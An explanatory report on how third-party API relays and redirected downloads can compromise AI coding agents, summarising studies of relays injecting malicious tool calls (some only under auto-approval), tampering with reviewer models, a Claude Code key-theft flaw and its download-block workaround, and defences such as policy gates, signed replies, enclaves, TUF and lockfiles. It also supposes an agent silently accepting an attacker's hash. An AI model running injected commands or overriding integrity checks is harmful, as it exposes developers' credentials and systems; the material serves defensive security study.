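Developers who buy access from a relay have chosen to trust it, but an attacker can also change the agent's API address without the developer knowing. *Caught in the Hook*, a report from the security company Check Point (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), showed that a repository could do this to Claude Code by including a project settings file for the agent. The file could set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the address to which Claude Code sends its requests.

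Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before working in it, but it sent several requests before they could answer. Each request contained the user's API key, and some seemed to include file names and recent commit messages. A developer who cloned a malicious repository and started Claude Code would have sent the key to the attacker without clicking on anything.

With the key, an attacker could run up charges and reach files that the developer's team had stored with Anthropic. The service blocked downloads of uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download. They showed that the key could be stolen and did not report altering any replies. In principle, once the user accepted the project, a server at the changed address could also have sent its own replies in place of the model's.

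Anthropic fixed the flaw on 28 December 2025, two months after Check Point reported it. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 5.3 out of 10. Claude Code now sends nothing until the user accepts the project. As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, the fix delays the requests but still lets projects set the API address, so a user who accepts without checking the settings file could still be at risk. Codex is stricter, because it accepts an API address only from the user's own configuration and ignores any set by a project (Vaughan, 2026, *Router-Side Injection*).

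A relay that a company runs for itself can be vulnerable too. LiteLLM, a popular open-source relay, stores the company's keys for its model providers. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) records a flaw that let any logged-in user direct one of LiteLLM's outgoing requests to a server of their choice, and LiteLLM then sent its provider keys there. LiteLLM had a list of settings that users weren't allowed to include in a request, but the list was incomplete and LiteLLM didn't check for those settings inside other fields.

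This attacker redirects their own request, so the flaw doesn't directly let them change a colleague's replies. OSV's severity score of 6.5 out of 10 likewise reflects a serious loss of secrets but no alteration of data. The developers published fixes, numbered 1.88.6 to 1.96.2, for nine release lines. They also suggested turning off a setting that lets users override connection details, but Crosley found that in one affected release the setting was already off by default and the flawed check ran anyway. A company that ran an affected version with users it didn't fully trust should upgrade and replace its provider keys.

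### What 428 relays did

Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. They bought access to the paid relays through Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and Shopify shops, and collected the free ones from public communities. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language sources, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source programs. The sample therefore covers the cheap, informal end of the market. It leaves out relays that companies run privately, and the study did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM.

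For each relay, the researchers opened an account and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment. The agent worked on tasks that normally involve shell commands, package installs and file changes. The researchers executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent reviewed anything suspicious. The researchers counted a relay as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or package.

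Nine relays did this, one paid and eight free, or about 2% of the sample. The 28 paid relays in the study are too few to show whether paying makes a difference. Seventeen free relays also led to someone using cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one led to the theft of a small amount of cryptocurrency.

Two of the nine relays injected code only under certain conditions. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent seemed to be running on auto-approval in a project written in Rust or Go. A developer who tried either relay with a few test requests would have found nothing wrong. Other relays may have had conditions that the tests never met, so nine is a minimum.

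Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays from a different part of the market, with English-language websites and payment by card or PayPal. They found no confirmed injection in 3,332 replies to coding and setup questions. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 2% of relays injected code, a sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. The requests were also separate questions, with no long agent sessions or real tool use, so they would not have triggered a relay that injects code only when an agent is on auto-approval.

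Four of the 20 relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. The tool they called did nothing, and the problem had disappeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, so it may have been a compatibility fault. Agent software should still reject any call to a tool it hasn't allowed.

### Decoys in the relay market

An honest relay can forward its traffic to one that is dishonest or that an attacker has taken over. To study this, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that relay operators use. Other people used it to process 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions.

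The researchers then set up decoy relays with known flaws or weak passwords, on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. The decoys received over 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Relay operators or others later began using them to carry customers' traffic, about 2 billion tokens. The researchers could read 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, which exposed 99 sets of credentials.

The researchers could have changed the commands in any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), auto-approval was on, so the agent would have run the changed commands without asking anyone. The users had no way to discover that their traffic was passing through a decoy. The 91% rate comes from people whose traffic ended up on badly secured relays, so it may not hold for Codex users in general, but these are the users most exposed to a malicious relay.

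### Filtering commands on the laptop

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can use without the provider's help. They built a relay to carry out their attacks and sent 1,000 requests per attack type through each of four agents, including Codex and Claude Code. None of the agents checked whether a reply was genuine. The rewritten calls arrived in valid form almost every time, although a permission prompt or sandbox could still have stopped some of them.

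The strongest defence was a policy gate, a program that checks each shell command before it runs. It blocks downloads from domains and installs of packages that aren't on its approved lists. The gate fails closed, meaning it stops any command it can't approve. It blocked all 500 commands with a changed address and all 500 with a changed package name. It also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, and all 10 were downloads from mirror sites missing from the approved domain list.

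Those attacks were designed without the gate in mind. When the researchers put the malicious file on an approved domain, or used an earlier step to save a script to disk for a harmless-looking command to run, every sample got through. An attacker could often host the file on GitHub, which most developers have to approve. The gate is still worth having, because it stops the simple rewrites that would have worked against the 401 sessions.

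Claude Code lets users add such a program as a hook, which runs before each tool call. Crosley notes that if the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code doesn't block the command. So the hook must explicitly refuse anything it can't understand, and the developer should check that it runs.

Anomaly screening scores each command for suspicious features, such as unusual arguments. It caught 89.0% of the plain injections, but only 50.0% of the changed package names and 50.9% of the injections that waited for a condition. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless commands. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost no changed package names. A misspelled name such as `reqeusts` looks much like any other package name, so a filter without a list of approved packages has little basis for flagging it.

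The third defence is a log of requests and replies. It doesn't block anything, but investigators can use it after an attack to find out which sessions used the relay and which credentials passed through it. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. All these results come from commands that the researchers generated, so the rates could be quite different in real projects.

### Four agents and four levels of injection

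In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do after a relay changes a reply. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing data and attacking the software supply chain. They inserted each one into three real bug-fixing tasks, giving 1,200 runs per setup. Each run replayed recorded model replies and changed one of them at a random point, so any difference in behaviour came from the injection.

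The four levels were increasingly hard to notice:

1. The relay replaced the whole reply with the malicious call.
2. It kept the reply and added the call at the end.
3. It added the call and had a model rewrite the explanation to match.
4. It had the model write the reply again, blending at each word what the model would say normally with what it would say if told to include the malicious call.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls at any level when running with full permissions, as expected, since these settings exist to let commands through. More restrictive settings also blocked none. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the model has instructions not to change anything, but the agent software still ran a tool call that arrived in the reply. Some settings have a second model review risky commands, but that model's replies also came through the relay, which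 could therefore tamper with the review.

The study did not cover settings in which a person approves each command. It also measured whether an agent refused a call, so it gives little evidence of how far a sandbox would limit the damage. Its three tasks are too few to represent coding work in general. But the result fits how these agents work, because none of them can check where a tool call came from.

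Users would have had trouble noticing the attack. When Claude Code was tested with four models, the first level of injection reduced the share of tasks solved by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in a code checker when the relay inserted a command to download a script with `curl -k` and run it. The agent ran the command without triggering a review.

Fu and colleagues then added defences to Claude Code. One was a list of approved domains and packages, much like the policy gate. The others were reviewer models, which the agent contacted directly so that the relay couldn't alter their verdicts. The table shows the percentage of malicious calls that each defence blocked.

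| Defence | Reply replaced | Call added | Explanation rewritten | Reply regenerated | Harmless calls among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

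The approved list did much worse in Fu and colleagues' test than in Liu and colleagues', probably because the attacks were different. Every attack in the earlier test involved a download or a package, which the list checks. Fu and colleagues also included malicious file edits and buggy code, which often involve neither. The earlier result is more relevant to a changed installer address, as long as the attacker doesn't use an approved domain.

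The reviewers' results may understate what a reviewer could do, because changes to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, never triggered a review. The study also used no reviewer from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Replies signed by the provider

All these filters check whether a command looks dangerous. A digital signature could instead show whether the command came from the provider. The provider would sign each tool call, and a program on the laptop would verify the signature before the agent ran it. A relay could still read the traffic, but it couldn't change a command without invalidating the signature.

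Luo and colleagues built a prototype. Signing the entire reply would cause false alarms, because honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing. The prototype therefore reduces the reply to the parts that determine what the agent does, namely the tool calls in order, their arguments and the reason the model stopped. It signs the value

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request and c is the part of the reply that the agent acts on. The function κ puts each into a standard form, and H computes a hash. Including the session and turn prevents a relay from reusing an old signed command.

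A relay could also remove the signature, so the program on the laptop is set in advance to reject unsigned replies. To check signatures, it needs the provider's public key from a source the relay doesn't control, such as the provider's own website. Signing doesn't protect a developer who gets both the agent software and the key from the company selling the relay.

In the tests, the prototype rejected every altered reply and accepted all 694 genuine ones. It added about 3 milliseconds per request, while the model took nearly 18 seconds to answer. But the tests covered only one relay program and didn't include relays that translate between providers' formats, and that translation could cause false alarms.

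A valid signature shows that the provider's model produced the command, but the command may still be unsafe, because the model may have followed hostile text on a web page. The signature also doesn't protect the download that follows. If only the reply were signed, the relay could still add instructions to the request, and the provider would sign whatever the model proposed. Luo and colleagues' prototype also signs requests, and it can encrypt messages so that the relay can read only what it needs to forward them.

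No major provider appears to have deployed signed replies. Liu and colleagues found none in April 2026, and Wu and colleagues say such protection wasn't available through the relays they tested. Signing takes very little computing, so the main obstacle is probably getting providers to agree on a format and support it. Luo and colleagues suggest putting the signature in an extra header, which existing software could ignore.

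### Relays in attested hardware

A relay operator can offer some protection without the provider's help by running the relay in an enclave, a part of the processor's memory that even the machine's owner can't read or change. The hardware computes and signs a hash of the program in the enclave, a process called attestation. The developer's laptop checks this hash before sending anything. If it matches a program that the developer trusts, the operator can't secretly run a different one.

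Xie and colleagues built such a relay, called AEGIS. The part that handles messages has only 851 lines of code and runs inside the enclave, where the operator can't read the messages. It passes requests and replies on unchanged and can send them only to addresses fixed in the program. Billing and account management run outside the enclave. AEGIS stopped every type of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, including the theft of passwords from requests, which signed replies alone can't prevent.

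AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. The same relay without the enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. Very large requests (4 megabytes) took an extra 183 milliseconds.

Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is trustworthy. Its code is short enough to make this practical. When the researchers planted ten flaws in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text. The enclave relies on ordinary certificates to identify the provider, so an attacker with a fraudulent certificate and control of the route could impersonate the provider. If the enclave forwards requests to an ordinary relay, that relay can read and change them.

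Unlike signed replies, attested relays are already on the market. Xie and colleagues name OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala, but say that clients of these services can verify the enclave only after sending a request, and that the services run larger programs that modify the messages. AEGIS itself is a research prototype. A developer who can reach the provider directly can leave out the relay and avoid the problem without either technology.

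## What does checking a hash or a signature prove?

A matching hash proves that two files are the same, and a valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key approved a file. Neither protects a redirected download unless the agent got the expected hash, or the right public key, from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

### How hard it is to match a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for software, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of `install.sh` changes about half of those bits.

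To get a malicious script past a hash check, an attacker needs one with the same hash as the real script. Cryptographers call such a file a second preimage, and a hash function is second-preimage resistant if nobody can find one in practice. The obvious method is trial and error. The attacker adds a comment to the malicious script, keeps changing the comment, and computes the hash each time. With SHA-256, each try has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so success takes about 2^256 tries on average. At 10^20 tries a second:

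2^256 ≈ 1.2 × 10^77 tries

1.2 × 10^77 ÷ 10^20 = 1.2 × 10^57 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^49 years

The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Faster hardware wouldn't change the conclusion, because even the whole Bitcoin network in 2025 computed similar hashes only about ten times as fast as 10^20 tries a second.

This holds only if the agent compares all 64 characters of the hash. An attacker needs about 4 billion tries to make a malicious file whose hash matches the first eight, which a laptop can do in minutes. A program should therefore make the comparison, since a person or a model may only glance at the hashes.

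An attacker who writes both files has an easier task. Lavi, for example, wrote both the harmless script that Cursor read and the malicious one that it ran. Such an attacker can look for any two files with the same hash, called a collision. With SHA-256, this takes about 2^128 tries, which is still about 100 billion years at the same speed. With MD5, an older hash function that some download pages still use, a laptop can find a collision in seconds.

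All these times assume that nobody knows a mathematical shortcut. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

### Where the expected hash comes from

A hash check doesn't stop an attacker who can replace both the file and its expected hash. Suppose example.org publishes `install.sh` alongside `install.sh.sha256`, which contains the script's hash. The agent downloads both files and compares the script's hash with the published one. If an attacker has redirected the traffic, the attacker supplies both a malicious script and its hash, so the check passes. The check would detect only a damaged or incomplete download. The program check in Lavi's harmless script had the same weakness.

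A hash from a separate service, such as the one on GitHub that exposed the Codecov attack, is better than one from the site that hosts the script. To fake a hash on GitHub, an attacker who hijacks example.org would also have to take over the publisher's GitHub account or redirect the agent's GitHub traffic with a valid certificate.

A hash that reached the host before the attack is safer still. It could be in a repository the developer cloned last month, or on a list the company keeps for its own machines. Lockfiles, which record the hashes of a project's packages, work this way. But each hash matches only one version of a file, so someone has to get a new one through a safe route for every release.

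An installer also has to stop if it can't complete the check, which engineers call failing closed. Many installers instead fail open, meaning that they print a warning and carry on if the checksum is missing. An attacker can get past these without supplying a false hash, by having the server respond that the checksum file doesn't exist. An installer that skips the check when the host lacks a hashing program also fails open, though an attacker on the network usually can't cause that.

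An agent may also override a hash check that has caught a malicious file. When a publisher releases a new version, developers normally fix the hash mismatch by copying the new file's hash into the project. An agent that sees a mismatch during an attack could do the same and record the hash of the attacker's file as the correct one. No experiment described so far has tested this, but Codex's response to certificate errors suggests it could happen.

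### What a signature adds

With signatures, the user needs one public key from the publisher, not a new hash for every release. The publisher creates a key pair and keeps the private key secret. To sign `install.sh`, the publisher's software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to make the signature. The agent's host computes the hash of the file it received, then uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. If an attacker changed the file, the check fails, and the attacker can't make a valid signature for the changed file without the private key.

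*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) describes the usual workflow, in which the user downloads the package and the public key, then verifies the signature. Downloading the key creates the same problem as downloading the hash. A README may tell users to fetch a key from example.org, add it to the system's trusted keys, and install the software from the same site. If an attacker has redirected the traffic, the agent installs the attacker's key and then uses it to verify the attacker's software. The damage can continue after the attack ends because the system may still trust that key.

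Linux distributions avoid this by including their keys with the operating system. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes two signing schemes. Debian signs a Release file, and a chain of hashes links that file to each package. Distributions that use the RPM format sign each package, and the administrator configures which keys to trust for each repository. Debian's mirrors can therefore use plain HTTP without letting an on-path attacker alter packages.

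SSH instead stores the server's key from its first connection, an approach called trust on first use. This protects a laptop that first connected before the attack. An agent that starts each task in a new container has no stored key, so every connection is a first use.

On Windows, a certificate authority vouches that a signing key belongs to a named company. The user's computer already has a list of trusted authorities, as it does for HTTPS. An updater still has to check the name on the certificate, because a criminal can sign malware with a valid certificate issued to another company.

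### Notepad++, June to December 2025

Attackers were able to hijack updates for the text editor Notepad++ because its updater didn't check signatures properly. *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach*, by the security company AISLE, explains how the updater worked. The updater sent the installed version number to notepad-plus-plus.org over HTTPS. The server replied with an update manifest, a short XML file with the address of the new installer. The updater then downloaded the installer into a temporary folder and ran it.

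In 2025 attackers broke into the shared server that hosted the page for these requests. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces in full the project's statement of 2 February 2026. According to the statement, the attackers redirected traffic from certain users to their own servers, which returned false manifests. These manifests gave the address of the attackers' program instead of the real installer. Investigators had not yet established exactly how the redirection worked.

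HTTPS offered no protection because the attackers controlled the real site's server. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) lists the URLs from which victims received the malicious files, all of which used plain HTTP and an IP address instead of a domain name. The genuine updater ran at least one of these files, and probably all of them.

The sources give different dates for the attack. The project puts the start in June 2025. The hosting company, Hostinger, says the attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when routine maintenance updated its core software. They kept a password or key for one of the company's internal services until 2 December, so they could have kept redirecting some update requests. A security expert who worked with the project thought the attack ended on 10 November. Kaspersky saw malicious updates between late July and October, with a break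 of about six weeks from early August.

The attackers chose their victims carefully. Kaspersky found about a dozen targeted machines. They belonged to people in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia; a government body in the Philippines; a financial organisation in El Salvador; and an IT company in Vietnam. Kaspersky could observe only machines that run its products, so the total was probably higher. The attackers changed their malware about once a month. According to the project's statement, researchers consider a Chinese state-sponsored group the likely culprit. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, reports an attribution to the group Lotus Blossom.

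NVD's *CVE-2025-15556* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, states that versions before 8.8.9 did not cryptographically verify the manifest or the installer. AISLE instead reports that the updater did some signature checking but did not verify the signer's certificate. In both accounts, an attacker who could redirect the update request could run any program with the user's permissions.

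Notepad++ also had trouble with its Windows code-signing certificate during this period, and it released version 8.8.2 without one. In the release announcement, the project advised users to check a separate GPG signature, or at least the published SHA-256 hash, to guard against man-in-the-middle attacks. Someone downloading the installer by hand could do this, but the automatic updater didn't. Later releases used a self-signed certificate.

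AISLE says the private key for that certificate was public on GitHub, which would have let anyone sign a program as Notepad++. The project's announcement, which AISLE quotes, mentions publishing only the root certificate, which is safe because a certificate contains no private key. If AISLE is right, even an updater that checked for the project's self-issued certificate could have accepted the attackers' program.

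The project fixed these problems in several steps. From version 8.8.7, it signed its programs with a certificate from GlobalSign, a commercial authority. Version 8.8.9, released on 9 December 2025, made the updater verify the installer's signature and certificate and stop if either check fails (Notepad++, 2025). Version 8.9, released on 27 December, dropped the self-issued certificate and began logging failed checks (Notepad++, 2025). In February 2026, version 8.9.2 added a check of the manifest's signature (donho, *Notepad++ v8.9.2 Release*).

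Checking the manifest as well as the installer closes a smaller gap. With version 8.8.9, attackers who controlled the server could no longer install their own program, but they could have written a manifest that pointed to an older installer with a genuine signature. With version 8.9.2, they can't write their own manifest, but they might still be able to save a signed one and send it again later, because the release notes don't mention an expiry date.

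The fixes couldn't protect people who still had the old updater, so the project told users to download version 8.9.1 and run the installer by hand. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 12 February 2026 and set a deadline of 5 March for fixing it.

Many install scripts that an agent runs work much like the old updater. They request the latest version from a server, then download and run the file at the address the server returns. A hash or signature on the script alone therefore doesn't cover the downloaded program.

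### Old versions, withheld updates and stolen keys

A signature normally remains valid after the publisher finds a security flaw in the file. An attacker who has redirected the agent's traffic can therefore serve a two-year-old installer from example.org that contains a known flaw, and it will pass the signature check because the publisher signed it. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a rollback attack when the files are older than ones the client has already seen.

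In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same old list of versions, so the client never learns that an update exists. Each signature on the list is genuine. The attacker doesn't install anything new, but can wait for someone to discover a flaw in the version the victim already has.

A laptop can resist rollback by recording the newest version it has received and rejecting anything older. A new container has no such record, so an agent that builds its environment from scratch for every task needs other evidence that the version list is current.

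Signatures also don't help if an attacker has stolen the signing key or can get someone else to sign. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, through its lead maintainer's compromised npm account. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, describes the incident and explains that npm signs each release with the registry's own key. That signature shows that a file came through npm, but not that the real maintainer published it.

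### How The Update Framework handles these attacks

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a public design for keeping software updates safe when an attacker can answer the client's requests. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. Its threat model includes an attacker who is on the network path or controls a mirror, which covers the redirected download of `install.sh`.

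TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients should accept for the other roles | Continued use of a stolen key after the publisher replaces it |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Substituted files and endless downloads |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the targets lists | Combining old and new lists that never existed together |
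| Timestamp | The hash and version of the current snapshot, with a short expiry time | Serving an old snapshot as if it were current |

Suppose example.org's tool comes with the root keys and updates itself through TUF. It downloads the timestamp file, checks its signature, and stops if the file has expired. It then downloads the snapshot and compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file. The targets list must have the version number given in the snapshot, and the new program must have the hash and size given in the targets list. The tool gets access to the new program only after all these checks pass.

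If an attacker sends a malicious program, it fails the hash check. If the attacker sends an old targets list that contains an old program, the version number doesn't match the snapshot. Sending a complete set of old files works only until the old timestamp expires, which may take a day. The attacker can't extend that period without the timestamp key. The expiry time also protects a new container with no record of earlier versions, as long as its clock is right.

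A program renews the timestamp signature automatically, so the timestamp key has to be on a server that is always online, which makes it the easiest key to steal. But a thief who has only this key can't approve a new file. The thief can at most keep renewing an old snapshot until the other metadata files expire. The publisher should keep the root keys offline, and TUF requires offline keys for any role that clients ultimately rely on to approve files.

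Each role can also require several signatures. With a threshold of two out of three, three people hold one key each and any two must sign. If an attacker steals one key, clients reject anything signed with that key alone. If the stolen key belongs to the root role, the other two holders can sign a new list of keys that omits it.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year and the thefts are independent. The chance that an attacker gets at least two of the three keys is then

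3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The improvement would be much smaller if all three people kept their keys on laptops in the same office, because one break-in could then expose them all. Requiring all three signatures would make theft harder still, but losing one key would leave the publisher unable to sign anything.

If an attacker gets enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, The Update Framework (TUF) can't repair the damage through normal updates. The publisher has to send new keys by another route, and TUF advises assuming the attacker has already installed malware on the affected machines.

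TUF also burdens publishers, who must keep signing new timestamps even when they have nothing to release. If they stop, updates fail for everyone. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures "heartbeats" and says they are by far the most controversial part of the design, because they address a fairly narrow threat.

An attacker on the network can still block updates completely. TUF ensures that the client detects this, but the software that uses TUF determines the response. If an agent responds to the error by downloading the program from the project's website with curl, TUF does not protect that download.

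TUF also doesn't secure the first installation, which matters more for `install.sh`. The client must already have the right root keys, and under the specification, people who download files by hand must check them another way. An attacker who replaces the script that installs the updater can supply an updater with the attacker's own root keys.

### Public logs of hashes and signatures

A transparency log is a public list of entries. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. Certificate logs apply this idea to websites. For software, an entry can record the hash of a release or that someone signed the release.

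The operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, the operator sends about log₂ n hashes. For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A client can also check that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, which exposes an operator who has changed an old entry.

The Go programming language has used a log like this since 2019. The first time anyone requests a particular version of a Go module (a package of code), Go's checksum database downloads the module and records its hash. By default, the `go` command checks each public module that is new to a project against this database, and stops if the hashes differ. An attacker can't forge the database's answer, because the `go` command already contains the database's public key.

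This prevents an attacker from sending a malicious file to only some users. If an attacker redirects one agent's download of a module that others have already used, the malicious copy's hash differs from the recorded one and the installation stops. But if the version was malicious when the database first recorded it, the hashes match. An attacker who compromises the publisher before a release can therefore still succeed, but every user gets the malicious file, which makes discovery more likely. Users and agents can also turn the check off with a setting.

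*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses temporary keys tied to a login identity. A developer or an automated build logs in, for example through GitHub, and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The software signs the release, records the signature in Sigstore's log, Rekor, and discards the key. Nobody has to protect a signing key for years, and a thief who breaks in later won't find one.

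An attacker who takes over the publisher's login can still get a valid certificate from Sigstore and record a valid signature in Rekor, its log. If clients accept only signatures that appear in the log, the attacker has to leave a public record. A publisher who watches the log can then notice a release that nobody on the team made, although some agents may already have installed it.

A client also has to know which identity to expect, since anyone can sign a file with Sigstore under their own name. The certificate for an automated build names the repository, the build workflow and the branch or tag. In Santos-Grueiro's data, a rule that required this full identity to stay the same raised an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two releases with such certificates, largely because branch or tag names had changed. A rule that compares only the repository should cause far fewer false alarms.

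### What package managers check by default

Most language registries now offer some signatures, but their standard installers don't require them. The table combines Santos-Grueiro's figures on what the registries publish with the installers' defaults as of 2025, which may have changed since. The percentages come from packages with regular releases, so they probably overstate how common signatures are among all packages.

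| Source | What is available | Does the usual installer check a signature by default? |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Registry signature on all sampled packages, Sigstore on 43% | No, only on request |
| PyPI (Python) | Sigstore on 40% | No |
| Maven Central (Java) | PGP signatures on 99% | No |
| crates.io (Rust) | Checksums only | No |
| RubyGems | Sigstore on about 6% of releases | No |
| Debian | Signed Release file | Yes |
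| Go | Public log of hashes | Yes, on the log, but not by the module's author |

Npm, pip and Rust's Cargo compare each download with a hash, which normally comes from the registry. This detects a bad copy on a separate download server. It doesn't help if an attacker has redirected requests for the registry itself and has a valid certificate, because the expected hash then comes from the attacker as well.

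Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has had an optional check that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. For example, it can block a version uploaded by hand if an automated build signed earlier ones. The check is meant to catch releases published from stolen accounts, but it could also help against redirected traffic if the attacker can't produce the usual evidence.

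Santos-Grueiro tested the check on 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. The check blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the others, mostly because maintainers had manually published fixes for older versions. One security fix, for the package semver, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Developers who want stricter security would therefore have to make an exception to get a security fix.

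The check would also have missed most attacks. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in the study had earlier releases with such evidence, so the check had nothing to compare for the rest. In a separate set of reconstructed attacks, the check flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of them by adding evidence of their own. These attackers had a maintainer's account or publishing token. Someone who only redirects traffic has neither, so the result may understate how well the check works for redirected downloads.

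Agent software appears to add little to these defaults. The harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested did no package checks of their own, so an agent that runs `npm install` gets only npm's checks. Less is documented about whether agent tools verify signatures on skills and tool servers before installing them.

An agent that pipes `install.sh` into bash runs it without even a hash check. If the operating system's own repository has the same tool, the agent can install it from there and get a signature check that uses a key that was on the host before the attack.

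## What does pinning a source prevent, and what does it cost?

Pinning means fixing in advance which version, content or key the agent's host will accept. Pinning the file's bytes, or the key that must have signed them, stops a redirected download, but pinning only a name does little. The main drawback is that someone has to change the pin before the host can accept a new version, including one that repairs a security flaw.

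### Names, contents and keys

The table lists pins from weakest to strongest, except for pinned keys, which come last because they work differently and aren't always stronger than a hash. For HTTPS, it covers the worst case, in which an attacker has redirected the traffic and holds a valid certificate.

| What the pin fixes | Example | What the attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | `https://example.org/install.sh` | The whole file |
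| Movable tag | `v1` in a git repository | All the files, by pointing the tag at another commit |
| Version number | Version 1.4.2 of a package | The whole package, sent under the same number |
| Git commit | A full 40-character identifier | Only what the project downloads later |
| Content hash | The SHA-256 hash of `install.sh` | Only what the script downloads later |
| Server key | The key that example.org's server must hold | Nothing, unless the attacker also has that key |
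| Signing key | The publisher's public key | Which signed release arrives, such as an old one |

When a file is requested by domain name, tag or version number, whoever answers the request decides which file to send. The real npm registry never accepts a second file under an existing version number, but a fake registry can. Tags are weaker still, because anyone who controls the project can move them. Ginesin (2026), in *Git Hash Chain Malleability*, mentions the compromise of trivy-action, a security scanning step for automated builds, in which attackers replaced the original commits with malicious ones.

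Curl's `--pinnedpubkey` option makes it reject any server whose public key doesn't match the pinned one, even if the server's certificate is valid. This would stop an attacker with a fraudulent certificate, but not one who has taken over the real server. Pinning also makes downloads fail whenever the site changes its key.

### Lockfiles

A project may depend on hundreds of packages, so package managers record the pins in a lockfile. The lockfile lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages depend on, usually with a hash for each. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared seven package managers and found that only Gradle's lockfile had no hashes.

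When npm downloads a package listed in the lockfile, it compares the archive's hash with the recorded one. If they differ, it stops with an EINTEGRITY error, which *How to fix npm err code EINTEGRITY issue* illustrates. A redirected download would cause this error, but so would a damaged file. In Go, a publisher can cause a similar error by changing a release without changing its version number.

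The lockfile can also disagree with the project's list of dependencies, for example after an agent adds a package or asks for a newer version. `npm install` then silently chooses a version that fits the list and updates the lockfile. The new hash comes from whichever server answered, so it offers no protection during that first download. The stricter command `npm ci` fails when the lockfile and the list disagree. The table shows how to get this behaviour in each version that Gamage and colleagues tested.

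| Package manager | Hashes in the lockfile? | How to reject an outdated lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Yes | `npm ci` |
| pnpm | Yes | `--frozen-lockfile` |
| Cargo (Rust) | Yes | `--locked` |
| Pipenv (Python) | Yes | `--deploy` |
| Poetry (Python) | Yes | Default |
| Go | Yes, in a separate file | Default |
| Gradle (Java) | No | Default, once the developer has turned lockfiles on |

An agent that clones a project gets these hashes only if the developers put the lockfile in the repository. In a sample of 4,859 active GitHub projects, 81.4% had done so. The share was 99.7% for Go and 0.9% for Gradle.

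### What a git commit identifier covers

A git commit is a snapshot of a project, and its identifier is a hash. According to Ginesin, the hash covers the project's files, the identifiers of the preceding commits, the names of the author and committer, the message and any signature. Each identifier therefore depends on the whole history up to that commit. Git computes these hashes from the data it receives, so a fake GitHub server can't attach a pinned identifier to different files.

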